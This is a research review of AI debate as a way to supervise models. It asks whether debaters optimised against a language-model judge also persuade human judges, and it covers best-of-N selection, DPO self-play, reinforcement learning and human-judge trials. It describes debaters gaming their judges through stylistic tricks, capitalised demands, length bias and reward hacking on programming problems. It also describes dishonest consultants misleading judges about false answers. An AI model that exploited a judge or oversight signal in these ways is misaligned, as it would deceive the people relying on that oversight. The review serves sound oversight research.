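# Transfer of persuasiveness from language-model judges to human judges in AI debate

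## Debate, its judges and what could transfer between them

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do reads the arguments and picks an answer. The method's inventors had human judges in mind, but researchers who want better debaters usually optimise them to persuade a language-model judge, because people are slow and expensive. The resulting debaters may also persuade people, or they may have learned tricks that work only on the model. "Persuasiveness" here means how often a debater gets the judge to pick its answer, true or not. "Transfer" means that a debater's effect on one judge carries over to a judge it was not optimised against.

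There is little direct evidence of this transfer. Only *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) appears to have optimised debaters against a model judge and then shown the debates to people. It optimised the debaters by sampling several arguments and keeping the one that a model rated most persuasive, not by training them.

### The debate game

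Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, set out the original rules of debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans toward Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, a flaw the judge had not thought of. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind. The judge has followed a single line of argument through a very large tree of possible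 ones, without having to compare beaches or temperatures.

Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. Suppose the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only moderately with the size of the question. If this judge checks one agent's answer directly, it can settle problems in the class NP, those with solutions that are quick to verify. If it judges a debate between perfect players, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is thought to be far larger. They present this only as an analogy. With real judges, debate depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and who is judging partly determines whether that claim holds. Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, raised the same concern, asking whether people can judge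 accurately if the debaters are better than the judges at persuasion and deception.

The first experiment already used a model as the judge. Irving and colleagues showed two debaters a handwritten digit and had them take turns revealing pixels, six in all, to a small image classifier. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. Its errors on random pixels were scattered, while the successful lies in debate clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspected this was because debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not point to the blank spot that rules out an 8. The debaters chose their moves by searching with full access to the judge, and they found the cases where that judge, under those rules, was easiest to fool.

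In the 2018 proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may agree. In most later experiments, researchers assign the sides so that one debater always defends a false answer. This lets them measure how much defending the true answer helps a debater.

### Consultancy and the hidden story

To tell whether the opponent adds anything, researchers need a comparison without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy as this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge questions the expert before choosing. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training models on people's ratings. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF rewards a model for merely sounding truthful, which is what a consultant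 defending a false answer tries to do.

Both protocols also need an expert who knows more than the judge. Michael and colleagues created that gap with QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions on long stories, by letting only the debaters read the story. They kept two of each question's four answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. They used only questions that most annotators got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story and that all annotators got right with unlimited time. The stories were obscure science fiction, so judges could hardly guess the answers. In 91% of the debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

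The judge reads the debaters' arguments and short quotations, and software compares the quotations with the text. In the version that Khan and colleagues used, each debater writes up to 150 words in each of three rounds. The software marks a quotation "verified" if it matches the story word for word and "unverified" otherwise, and the judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Without this check, a debater could invent a story in which its answer is right. Khan and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can supply verified evidence.

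Two careful judges could disagree over the same transcript, as an example from *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) shows. The question is "Where did Dan bring Blote in the carrier?", and the choices are a time machine factory and a prison. The prison is correct. The debater for the factory offered three verified quotations, including a phone-book entry for a firm called "Time, Incorporated" and a remark about an "assembly area". The debater for the prison relied on a passage in which Dan mutters that this is where "they do time" and the machine flickers through a barred door, but that quotation failed the check. A judge who strictly applies the rule about quotations has a reason to choose the factory, while one who notices the pun has a reason to choose the prison.

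Michael and colleagues used skilled people as the experts, many of them from New York University's debate team, and found that human judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the expert, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, and the difference between the protocols disappeared. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story, repeated earlier quotations, and was poor at defending wrong answers. A trial with weak debaters therefore gives little evidence about debate between strong ones, which is a good reason to make the debaters better at winning before testing the method.

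### Why a model judges, and whether that is temporary

Improving debaters takes many verdicts. Picking the best of 16 samples for every argument in a three-round debate means scoring 96 arguments. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model over many rounds of trial and reward, needs far more. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked their model judge for eight separate verdicts on each attempt. By comparison, Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements over their whole project, and these took annotators more than a thousand hours. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models.

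Irving and colleagues expected human judging to be expensive, so they proposed training a model to predict human verdicts, letting it judge most of the debates, and measuring how well it matched people by showing the same debates to both. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that accompanied the paper, likewise named the eventual judges as people or models trained on a sparse set of human judgements. If the model judge stands in for people in this way, optimising a debater against it works only if the debater's persuasiveness transfers to people and does not mislead them.

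Most of the model judges in later experiments are not stand-ins in quite this sense. Khan and colleagues prompted a general-purpose model to act as the judge. Radhakrishnan trained a judge on the correct answers to the questions, not on people's decisions. Training of that kind may make a judge more accurate without making it any more like a person, so researchers would need to test how closely it resembles human judges.

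*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an August 2026 Google DeepMind post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about the paper of the same name, takes a different view of the human role. They see no hope of getting fast human verdicts on tasks where one attempt can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and they expect current AI systems to supply the reward for training the next generation. In their account, people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. One player, Alice, solves a problem, and another, Bob, attacks the solution. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first answer. Bob is there to make the training signal accurate, and he may even lie.

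Transfer matters less on this view, because it does little harm if people find Bob unconvincing, as long as Alice's solutions are correct. In mathematics, where Kenton and colleagues ran their experiments, reference answers can settle whether they are. For tasks without reference answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful model, held out from training, as a substitute. But an auditor still has to read some of the work and decide whether the judge was right. The auditor is then judging a small sample, and persuasive errors can mislead them too. A permanent model judge therefore reduces the problem of transfer but probably does not remove it.

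### Four things that could transfer

Persuasiveness could transfer from language-model judges to human judges in several senses. A test with human judges might reproduce the ranking of debaters, the size of the differences between them, the advantage a debater has when defending the correct answer, or the success of particular ways of arguing. It might also reproduce some of these but not others.

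Ranking and size are easiest to separate with the scale that Khan and colleagues use. They start from the win rate, the share of debates a debater wins before a given judge. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, they have the two debaters swap answers and average the results. They then fit an Elo rating, the skill score familiar from chess, so that the gap between two ratings predicts the result:

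win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) / 400))

Here E₁ and E₂ are the two debaters' ratings. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64% and a lead of 200 points gives 76%.

Three hypothetical debaters might be rated 200, 100 and 0 from a model judge's verdicts, but 40, 20 and 0 from people's verdicts. The order is the same, so the model's verdicts are enough to choose the best debater. But the best debater beats the worst 76% of the time before the model and only 56% of the time before people, so most of its advantage is lost. The spread of ratings also varies between model judges. When Khan and colleagues had different models judge the same matches, stronger judges spread the debaters over a wider range than weaker ones did.

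The advantage of the correct side is the debater's rating when it defends the true answer minus its rating when it defends the false one. This advantage is what matters for debate, and it can disappear even when overall persuasiveness stays the same. Suppose a debater is rated 250 on the correct side and 100 on the wrong side based on a model judge's verdicts, but 180 and 170 based on people's verdicts. Its average rating is 175 in both cases, but its advantage is 150 points with the model and only 10 with people. When two copies of it debate each other, the formula predicts that the model picks the true answer about 70% of the time and people about 51% of the time. A study that reported only overall win rates would miss this difference. Conversely, if people are better than the model at telling a decisive quotation from an irrelevant one, the advantage could be larger with human judges even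 if the differences between debaters are smaller.

Debaters can also pick up particular ways of arguing. In early runs, before he trained the judge alongside the debater, Radhakrishnan saw the debater learn stylistic cues that the judge favoured. When defending a wrong answer, it would first grant that the right one might appear correct "at first glance", then claim that a closer look supported its own side. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found cruder habits in their critic, Bob, which wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that the judge must rule against Alice because her solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

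People may well find the capitals more irritating than convincing. But the critic also tried to point out specific mistakes where there were any, and that skill could transfer to human judges even if the effect of the capitals did not. The critic might then keep its rank among other critics, with a smaller lead. Alternatively, if its last gains in training came entirely from the capitals, people might prefer an earlier version, and the ranking would flip.

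Good transfer can also be a problem, because people, like models, can be swayed by style. Michael and colleagues attributed 8% of human judges' mistakes in debates partly to rhetoric and style. If a trick works on both the model and people, a human test will confirm the model's wrong verdicts. Only known correct answers can expose such errors, which is one reason so much of this research uses questions with answer keys.

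### Who has tested what

The studies differ in whether they optimised the debaters and in whose verdicts decided the outcome. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters with a variant of Direct Preference Optimization, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the preferred one of two responses. In an earlier Google DeepMind study, Kenton and colleagues (2024) used less informed models as judges. The debaters in that study were not trained to win, according to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*. Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied how prior beliefs affect both human and model judges. Carro and colleagues, who build on that study, describe its judges but don't mention whether its debaters were optimised.

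| Study | How the debaters were optimised | Against which judge | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | Not optimised: human debaters and prompted GPT-4 | None | People |
| Radhakrishnan (2023) | Reinforcement learning in self-play (debates against copies of itself); best-of-N selection | A judge based on Claude 2, in some runs trained alongside the debater | Models based on Claude 2 |
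| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Best-of-N selection; for some debaters, revision after critiques | GPT-4-Turbo, which scored candidate arguments | Several models and 21 people |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Not trained to win | None | Less informed models |
| Arnesen and colleagues (2024) | Preference training on multi-turn debates | A trained judge model | A judge model |
| Rahman and colleagues (2025) | None mentioned by Carro and colleagues | None mentioned | People and models |
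| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Reinforcement learning in self-play | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, kept frozen | The same frozen model, checked against reference answers |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Not optimised: prompted Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 507 people and several models |

The studies that optimised debaters most heavily had no human judges. Radhakrishnan listed experiments with people as a next step. Carro and colleagues had the largest group of human judges whose size is given here, but their debaters had never been tuned to any judge, so differences between human and model judges in that study reflect the judges and can't show the effect of optimisation. Khan and colleagues used both optimisation and human judges, but they optimised by selecting among samples, which can only pick arguments the model would already have produced. Reinforcement learning can push a debater towards arguments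 it would otherwise almost never have written, including ones that exploit the judge.

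## How debaters are optimised against a model judge

Researchers can use a model judge to make a debater more persuasive in two ways. They can have the judge score several arguments the debater has written and enter only the highest-scoring one in the debate, which leaves the debater unchanged. Or they can train the debater with the judge's scores as the reward, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes.

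### Best-of-N selection

In best-of-N, the debater writes N arguments and a second model, the preference model, picks the most persuasive. Khan and colleagues used N = 16 in their main experiments, with GPT-4-Turbo as the preference model. Each round went as follows:

1. The debater read the story and the debate so far, and wrote candidate arguments for its assigned answer. A sampling temperature of 0.8, which makes the output fairly random, kept the candidates from being near-copies of each other.
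2. Software stripped out the debater's private notes, rejected arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150, and checked the quotations against the story. The debater wrote three times as many candidates as the method required, so that enough of them survived.
3. The preference model read each candidate under a prompt much like the judge's, without seeing the story. Both debaters wrote at the same time, so there was no real opposing argument to set beside the candidate. The researchers supplied a dummy one: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
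4. The preference model answered with a single letter, A or B. The candidate's score was the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the debater's own letter.
5. The candidate with the highest score went into the transcript, and the researchers discarded the rest.

The debater receives no explanation of why one argument scored higher, and it starts the next round no better at arguing than before.

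The dummy opponent makes the scores less informative than they look. In one example, a man named Gorb claims to come from an Earth-like planet, the narrator suspects a scam, and the debater must show that the narrator doesn't regard Gorb as a hero. Two candidate arguments scored −0.00015 and −0.048, which correspond to probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%. Either would easily beat an opponent who offers no evidence. The selection therefore depends on small differences between probabilities near 100%, and it can't account for how well an argument would survive a good reply.

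Khan and colleagues also found that the 16 candidate arguments for a false answer varied more in score than the 16 for a true one, so best-of-N selection had a wider range to choose from on the false side. They took the wider spread to mean that there are many poor ways to defend a false answer, and that best-of-N discards the unpersuasive ones.

There is a mathematical limit on how far selection can move a debater from its ordinary behaviour. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in units called nats, which is zero if selection changes nothing and grows as the selected arguments become less typical of the model. For best-of-N it is at most

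ln N − (N − 1)/N

This follows from the ranking of the arguments alone. Each argument's score can be replaced with its percentile u, from 0 to 1, among all the arguments the debater might write. An argument drawn at random is equally likely to fall at any percentile, while the best of N has density N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the selected arguments, or ln N plus (N − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/N, so the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

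With N = 16 the limit is about 1.8 nats per argument, or 5.5 over a three-round debate. Doubling N to 32 raises it only to 2.5 nats per argument. GPT-4-Turbo debaters became no more persuasive beyond N = 16, but Khan and colleagues had also raised the temperature for N = 32 and suspected that this made the arguments too varied.

Best-of-N can make an argument at most N times as likely as it was before. If a debater uses an odd trick once in 10,000 arguments, best-of-16 will use it at most 16 times in 10,000, however well it works on the judge.

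### Critique and refinement

For some debaters, Khan and colleagues used critique-and-refinement. A critic model that can see the story writes several critiques of the debater's argument, each with at most two bullet points. A preference model estimates how likely each critique is to help, and the debater rewrites its argument using the highest-rated one. Researchers can combine the two methods by sampling several first drafts and several rewrites and having the judge's preference model choose among them.

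Rewriting made debaters more persuasive than they were with a single unrevised argument, but it helped less than best-of-N did. Best-of-16 did better than rewriting even though both take 16 model calls, which rewriting uses for four drafts, eight critiques and four rewrites.

Khan and colleagues suggest that models find it harder to write a useful critique than to recognise a good argument. The failures they describe are consistent with this. Critics asked for evidence that the story didn't contain, and debaters on the false side then conceded more often. When critiques had five bullet points, debaters tried to address all of them and ignored the word limit. Some rewrites mentioned the critique, which the judge wasn't supposed to know about. Another reason may be that, in the basic version, no model scores the rewritten argument, so the judge's preferences affect the argument only through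 a guess about which critique will help.

The method had looked better in early trials. Rewritten arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, and GPT-4-Turbo favoured long arguments when judging. Khan and colleagues couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved until they imposed strict word limits. Anyone optimising against a model judge faces this difficulty, because a higher win rate can come from better evidence or from a weakness in the judge.

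### Putting debaters on one scale

Khan and colleagues compared 20 debaters in a Swiss tournament, which pairs players with similar results and avoids playing every possible match. The debaters were versions of GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two Claude models with different amounts of selection and rewriting. Each played four opponents on 291 questions.

Khan and colleagues fitted Elo ratings jointly to the win rates by minimising the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed win rates. Only the gaps between ratings affect the predictions, so they set plain Claude 2.1 to zero. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141 across all the model judges, which predicts that it beats plain Claude 2.1 in 69% of debates.

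They fitted the separate ratings for true and false answers in the same way, comparing one debater's rating for arguing the true answer with its opponent's rating for arguing the false one.

### Training through self-play

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues trained the debater itself. They started with a version of Llama3-8B that could read a whole story. Llama3-8B is an open model much smaller than GPT-4-Turbo. They first trained it to imitate 2,574 debate speeches. Human debaters gave 564 of these. The other 2,010 came from Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo debater and had already been chosen by GPT-4-Turbo through best-of-32 selection. The judge in the next stage was also GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts.

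In that next stage, the model debated copies of itself over two turns. To learn which speeches worked, Arnesen and colleagues used "branching rollouts". They picked one side as the target and had it write two alternative opening speeches, while the opponent wrote one. This gave two versions of the debate. In the second turn of each, the target again wrote two alternatives, which made four complete transcripts. The judge read each one and gave its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the target's answer was correct.

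The judge's confidence is the reward. A second speech appears in only one transcript and gets that transcript's reward, while an opening speech gets the average reward of the two transcripts that follow from it. For example, if the judge's confidence is 0.8 and 0.6 in the two debates that follow the first opening, and 0.5 and 0.3 in the two that follow the second, the openings get rewards of 0.7 and 0.4. This gives three pairs of speeches to learn from, one pair of openings and two pairs of second speeches. Arnesen and colleagues did this for both sides of every question, which gave six pairs per question.

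Arnesen and colleagues trained on these pairs with a modified form of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Ordinary DPO records only which of two speeches was better. Their version also uses how much better it was. It first turns the rewards into a target preference:

P = σ(γ·r(y₀) − γ·r(y₁))

It then works out what preference the model's own probabilities imply:

P_θ = σ(β·[ln(π_θ(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x)) − ln(π_θ(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x))])

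Training reduces the mismatch between the two, along with a small extra term:

loss = H(P, P_θ) + α·S(y_w)

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the prompt, and y₀ and y₁ are two speeches for the same side at the same point in the debate.
- r is the reward, the judge's average confidence after that speech.
- γ sets how strongly a difference in confidence counts. It was 7 for debaters and 10 for consultants.
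- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to speech y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it.
- β, set at 0.5, controls how closely the model must stay to that frozen copy. A larger value holds it closer.
- H is the cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between the two preferences and is smallest when they are equal.
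- y_w is the speech with the higher reward, S is a loss that falls as the model gives that speech more probability, and α, set at 0.005, keeps this term small.

(The paper prints π_θ(y_w) where S stands here. Taken literally, that would penalise the better speech, but the accompanying text describes the term as encouraging it.)

For the two openings above, the rewards differ by 0.3, so the target preference for the first is σ(2.1), or 89%. If they differed by only 0.01, the target would be 52%, and the model would learn almost nothing from the pair. Ordinary DPO would treat both cases as a clear win. Ignoring the small extra term, the loss for the first pair is lowest when the model has multiplied the odds of the better opening over the worse one by about 67. Training on thousands of pairs won't achieve that for every pair, but it pushes the model strongly in that direction and, unlike selection,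 changes how the model argues on questions it hasn't seen.

Arnesen and colleagues ran two training iterations, each adding 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions. They also compared different rewards, and the judge's plain confidence worked best. Debaters trained on the logarithm or the log-odds of that confidence won only 41% and 42% of debates, respectively, against debaters trained on the plain confidence. All three versions beat ordinary DPO.

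### Reinforcement learning with Claude 2

The runs in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* came earlier and used a simpler game. A fine-tuned Claude 2 wrote one argument for each of the two answers, and neither argument responded to the other. The judge read both arguments and gave each answer a raw score. Radhakrishnan set the reward for each argument to its own answer's score minus the other answer's score. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then trained the model to favour the kind of argument that won. At first he added a second reward from a general preference model, but later runs gave similar results without it.

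The difference in raw scores is the log-odds of the judge's verdict. Moving the judge from 98% to 99% confident therefore adds about 0.7 to the reward, while moving it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4. If the reward were the judge's confidence itself, these changes would add 0.01 and 0.10. Training on log-odds thus gives a debater more incentive to push an already persuaded judge towards certainty. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes the debater's arguments more or less convincing to people.

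Radhakrishnan found that debater ratings rose with training, and that choosing the best of several samples from the trained debater raised them further, though the longest run he describes lasted only 50 steps. He also read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them, and thought the debater was learning to find better evidence for whichever answer it had to defend.

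### Whether better debaters made the model judge more accurate

A more persuasive debater is useful only if the judge also becomes more accurate. Khan and colleagues found that when copies of the same debater argued against each other, GPT-4-Turbo picked the true answer more often if the debater had a higher Elo rating. It was right 76% of the time with their best-of-16 debaters, compared with 48% when it saw only the question and the two answers. The test questions differed from those in the tournament that produced the ratings, and the trend also held with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges.

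The underlying model affected a debater's rating more than selection did. Much of the trend therefore comes from comparing GPT-4-Turbo with weaker models, which weakens it as evidence about optimisation. Arnesen and colleagues describe the trend as ambiguous among the strongest, GPT-4-level debaters.

Consultants showed the opposite pattern. When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive consultants, those defending false answers improved most, and the judge's accuracy fell. With best-of-16 consultants, the judge was right only 54% of the time. The researchers attribute this to ordinary training, which had already made the models good at defending true answers and so left more room for selection to improve their defence of false ones.

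Part of the fall is arithmetic, though. Half of all consultants defend a false answer, so a judge that sides with the consultant 90% of the time can be right at most 60% of the time, even if it accepts every true answer. Arnesen and colleagues note that the judge in this experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. In a debate between two copies of a model, one copy always loses, so greater skill doesn't cap the judge's accuracy in this way.

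Their own experiment used a judge that was less inclined to agree. Over training, the debater's win rate against the average version of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points on a test of 433 questions (p < 10⁻⁶). The gain appeared both on questions that the untrained debater could answer and on those that it got wrong. Consultants also became more persuasive, with their win rate rising from 36% to about 50%, but judge accuracy showed no trend. The judge never sided with them much more than half the time, so the arithmetic ceiling was not a problem, which may be why accuracy did not fall.

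Under the Elo formula, the rise in win rate from 31% to 67% is a gain of about 260 rating points, which predicts that the final debater beats the first one 82% of the time. The measured figure was 82.5%. By contrast, 4 points of accuracy correspond to only about 40 extra rating points of advantage for the correct side when accuracy is around 77%, the average for debate in this study. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because the tournament decided each win over a pair of debates with the sides swapped. Still, the debater seems to have become much better at defending either answer and only slightly better at defending true ones in particular.

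It is also unclear how much the arguing contributed. Arnesen and colleagues tested "double consultancy", in which the judge reads speeches for both answers side by side but the speakers never see each other's. The judge was 75% accurate, compared with 77% in debate and 68% in ordinary consultancy. It was as accurate in one-turn debates, which left no room for replies, as in two-turn debates. The judge seems to have benefited mainly from seeing evidence for both sides. Over the course of training, the number of words quoted from the story rose by 96% for debaters and fell by 70% for consultants.

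Radhakrishnan found no "strong effect" of debater rating on judge accuracy, although he reports no significance test. He saw no comparable rise in quotation, which may partly explain why his results differ, but the studies also used different models, numbers of turns and training methods. Training the judge on the correct answers raised its accuracy, averaged over all the debaters, from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the questions stayed at about 67%, so the trained judge had learned something about weighing arguments and hadn't just picked up hints from the wording of the questions.

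The positive results may also depend on the task. Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debaters built on Gemma, GPT-3.5 and Gemini models, using selection for only one of them. Judge accuracy rose with debater rating on stories that the judge couldn't read, but not on mathematics, logic and science questions, where the judge could see the whole problem but reasoned less well than the debaters. Similarly, in preliminary trials by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 did worse on nine of ten sets of ordinary questions when it judged debates between copies of itself than when it answered alone. A weaker judge, Claude 2, gained nothing from GPT-4's debates. In the story task, quotations give the judge facts that it can't get any other way. In the other tasks, the judge has to decide whether an argument is sound, and a more persuasive debater doesn't necessarily make that easier.

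All of these results come from 2023 and 2024 models. Radhakrishnan suspected that he found no effect because of the models' limited abilities, and Arnesen's debater was small even for its time. Neither the gains nor the failures reliably predict what current models would do.

### Best-of-N as a stand-in for training

The scalable-oversight team at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, has returned to best-of-N with newer models to see what debate training might do without running the training. Their game, unlike debate between two assigned answers, has a proposer write a solution to a problem and a critic argue that the solution is wrong. In some versions the proposer replies. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The team measures how often the selected solution is correct, because a developer who trained this way would want a better proposer. The proposer can improve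 without the judge becoming more accurate.

In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both proposer and critic, and the open model Qwen3.6-35B was the judge. The 28 problems covered programming, formal proofs in Lean, and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. The team chose problems that Sonnet solved between 5% and 60% of the time. For each problem, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 replies to every critique, which took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500.

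With all these samples scored, they can calculate the effect of selection without generating anything more. If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom in a pool of N, the chance that the best of n random draws from the pool is that solution is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw beats the solution, and the second is the chance that every draw is worse. The top solution out of 50 therefore has an 18% chance of being the best of 10 draws, compared with 2% in a single draw. To imitate a contest, they first apply this formula to the critiques of each solution, favouring those that most lower the judge's score for it. They then apply it to the solutions, using their scores after these critiques. Critiques of the actual solution thus replace the dummy opponent that Khan and colleagues used.

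Best-of-N could be criticised for resembling a single step of training, when nobody trains for only one step. Arcadia Alignment answers that a single training step barely changes a model's output, while selection moved the proposer's win rate by more than 20 percentage points. They also saw reward hacking with as few as 10 samples, which suggests that selection applies enough pressure to reveal a judge's weaknesses. They cite Gao and colleagues, who found that accuracy follows a similar curve against the judge's score under selection and under reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning goes further along it. They therefore trust the direction of their results more than the size, and regard success under selection as necessary but not sufficient for training to work.

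When the team selected solutions using the judge alone, without a critic, accuracy on the ARC puzzles rose by 20 points. On the programming problems, the win rate rose while accuracy fell, which is reward hacking. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. A further reply from the proposer helped on programming and ARC but hurt on the Lean proofs. Selecting for better critics made no measurable difference overall compared with using a critic that was prompted but not optimised, though the experiment had too few problems to detect a small benefit.

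One programming example shows the kind of critique that stronger selection favours. The solution was an incorrect formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network. In the weak critique, the critic said the formula was wrong but found no case where it failed, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In the strong critique, the critic tested a centre point with two neighbours, where the formula gives 6, and said the right answer was 4. The judge's estimate dropped to zero. The right answer is actually 5, because reaching the first neighbour takes one step and reaching the other takes four more on average. The critic was right that the formula fails, and the judge reached the correct verdict, but the number that seems to have persuaded the judge was false.

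Best-of-N also picks the winner separately for each problem. In reinforcement learning, a debater can learn one habit that sways the judge on every problem. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect this kind of reward hacking, and it plans to compare its results with full training runs.

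## What human judges made of debaters selected by a model judge

Researchers need to know how people respond to unselected debaters before they can tell whether selection by a model judge makes a debater more persuasive to people. Michael and colleagues provide this baseline with a study in which people judged every session, including those in which GPT-4 argued guided only by a prompt.

### Debaters that nobody had optimised

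Nineteen people, twelve of them student debaters, served as both debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including at most 250 quoted from the story. A consultant could write twice as much, so the limit on total text per round was the same in both protocols. The judge replied with questions or comments, gave a probability for each answer, and decided whether to continue.

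The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the true answer, minus 0.05 for each time they prolonged the session. A debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the debater's answer. Everyone saw the correct answer as soon as a session ended, so the human debaters, unlike GPT-4, could learn over many sessions what persuaded human judges.

| Expert and protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Judge's average score |
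|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

On a logarithmic score, a judge who says 50–50 at the start and stops there gets −1. By that measure, only the human debates left judges better off than guessing. Judges picked the right answer in 78% of the GPT-4 debates, but those debates gave them no information on average, because confident mistakes lower the score sharply. For example, putting 95% on the wrong answer scores −4.3.

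The two GPT-4 rows allow only a weak comparison between debate and consultancy. With 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the 95% margin on the difference in accuracy is about 12 points either way, even if every session is treated as independent. Debate with plain GPT-4 could have been anywhere from 14 points worse than consultancy to 10 points better. The conditions also ran at different times. Michael and colleagues added consultancy in June 2023 and GPT-4 in July, several months after the human debates began, and the mix of participants changed during that time.

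GPT-4's weakness at defending false answers is clearer. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the false answer and 74% of the time when it defended the true one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges notice when the consultant lies badly but never fully trust it when it is honest. Judges also gave GPT-4 an average of 1.6 on a five-point scale for how well it engaged with its opponents' arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters.

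Judges chose the wrong answer in about 24 of the human debates. In 46% of these, the debater for the true answer had left out important evidence. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply. Michael and colleagues attributed 8% of the mistakes partly to rhetoric and style, but that is only about two debates, too few to tell how easily style sways people.

### The main trial with selected debaters

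Khan and colleagues hired 30 people through Pareto, an annotation platform, at $35 an hour. In the first week, the judges judged 24 questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answer after each one. These questions were easier than the test questions. In the second week, they judged 24 questions about the harder science-fiction stories without feedback. The researchers then dropped the people who agreed least with the rest of the group and those who wrote poor explanations. They ignored accuracy because anyone using debate in practice would have no answer key. The remaining 21 spent an hour or two on a game that teaches people to give well-calibrated probabilities.

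These were practised judges, chosen partly for agreeing with one another. Someone reading a debate for the first time might respond differently.

The main test had 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the arguments, and another copy of GPT-4-Turbo chose each one from 16 candidates. The 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts across four protocols. In static debate and static consultancy, they read a finished transcript. GPT-4-Turbo asked the consultant's questions in the static consultancies. In the interactive versions, the judges could question the debaters or the consultant directly. The software generated a new transcript for every verdict, so no two judges read the same one.

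| Judge | No transcript | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048). Asking questions made no difference to their accuracy in debate. In a separate experiment with 24 questions and 480 verdicts, people without a transcript were 60% accurate.

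The advantage of the correct side therefore carried over to people. Under the Elo formula, people's 88% accuracy corresponds to an advantage of about 350 points, and GPT-4-Turbo's 76% to about 200. Selection by GPT-4-Turbo evidently didn't produce debates that misled people on a large scale. But this doesn't show that selection helped, because people may simply be better judges than GPT-4-Turbo was. They were also 12 percentage points more accurate without any transcript, so part of their lead may not come from the debates.

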